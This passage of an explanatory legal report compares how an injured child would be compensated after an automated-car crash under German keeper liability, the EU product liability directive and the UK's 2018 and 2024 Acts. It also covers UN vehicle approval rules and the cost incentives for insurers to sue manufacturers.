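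The policy can limit what the insurer owes the car's owner if the owner failed to install a safety-critical update. The insurer can't use that failure to deny the child compensation, but it may be able to reclaim the money from the owner.

The insurer can then pursue anyone else who is legally liable, including the manufacturer. It would rely on negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which has neither the EU directive's new presumptions nor its express rules on updates. The 1987 Act's development risk defence is also more generous to producers, because the test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". A company with a very rare failure would therefore have a slightly better chance of avoiding liability in an English court than in a German one.

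### The unfinished Act of 2024

The 2018 Act protects the child only if the government has officially recognised the vehicle as automated. Under a new process in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle will have to pass a "self-driving test" by showing that it can drive itself safely and legally. A car being trialled without that recognition would seem to fall outside the insurer-first scheme, so a child it injured would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

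Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to publish principles for judging safety. These principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Koopman judged the Santa Monica crash by much the same standard.

However, the standard helps the government decide whether to authorise a vehicle; it doesn't determine whether a particular child is compensated. "A level of safety" could also mean an average over millions of miles, in which case a car with a faulty swerve rule might still pass. The UK government's consultation paper on the principles, *Automated Vehicles*, suggests that a regulator might also use them when deciding whether to investigate an incident or impose a sanction. That would make it easier to apply the standard to a single bad manoeuvre.

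Each authorised vehicle will have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how the vehicle drives. A car that needs no human in charge will also have a licensed operator, which keeps it roadworthy and responds to breakdowns and other incidents. If the car swerved into a child, regulators would look first at the self-driving entity. If it then blocked an ambulance for half an hour because nobody responded, they would probably look at the operator.

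Much of the British framework isn't in place yet. Lewis Silkin's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, shows that the government was still consulting on the safety principles in June 2026 and planned a separate consultation on the authorisation process. The government aims to have the necessary regulations ready by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

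### UN rules on approving vehicles

UN regulations set technical conditions for approving vehicles. They don't govern compensation, but they can affect a product claim. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that drive a car along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. Germany approved one from Mercedes-Benz and one from BMW, but both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop their systems because of high costs and weak demand.

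The regulation requires a car to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". Its original version also prohibited the car from crossing a lane marking during an emergency swerve. A car following that version would therefore brake for the ladder whether or not a child was in the next lane. This protects the child, but the car might hit a person lying in its own lane even when the next lane was empty.

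If that happened, the manufacturer could try another defence in the EU directive, for defects that result from complying with the law. The injured person might then lose the product claim, but in Germany the keeper's insurer would still have to pay.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which UN News described in 2026, covers robotaxis. Drafts required manufacturers to present a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) and to monitor their vehicles after release. This suits rare failures better than a fixed list of tests, because manufacturers have to explain how they look for situations missing from the list. UN vehicle regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one may have little practical effect before 2027.

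### Who has to explain the code?

| | Who pays the child | What she has to prove | Must she explain the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German keeper liability | The keeper's insurer | The car's operation injured her | No |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer or importer | Injury, defect and causal link, with help from presumptions | Partly, but the company may have to explain it instead |
| British Act of 2018 | The car's insurer | A recognised automated car, driving itself, at least partly caused her injury | No |

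For an injured child, the German system is the best of these. It already applies to every car on the road, and she can use it even if no one ever finds the technical cause of the crash. The British scheme would be nearly as good, but it depends on an authorisation process that doesn't exist yet. The EU directive matters most when the injury exceeds the German cap, or in a country where the victim would otherwise have to prove a driver's fault.

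Compensating the child quickly doesn't fix the swerve rule. Suppose an insurer pays €30,000 for a broken leg, and finding the fault in the car's planning software would cost €100,000. The insurer would lose money by suing the manufacturer over that one claim, even if it were certain to win. The manufacturer might never have to explain the crash, and its other cars could keep the same rule.

The directive makes such a lawsuit somewhat more attractive, because an insurer that takes over the child's claim can use the same disclosure rules and presumptions. An insurer that covers a whole fleet can also investigate ten similar crashes together. At €30,000 each, they would cost it €300,000, enough to justify the €100,000 investigation if somebody notices that the crashes have the same cause.
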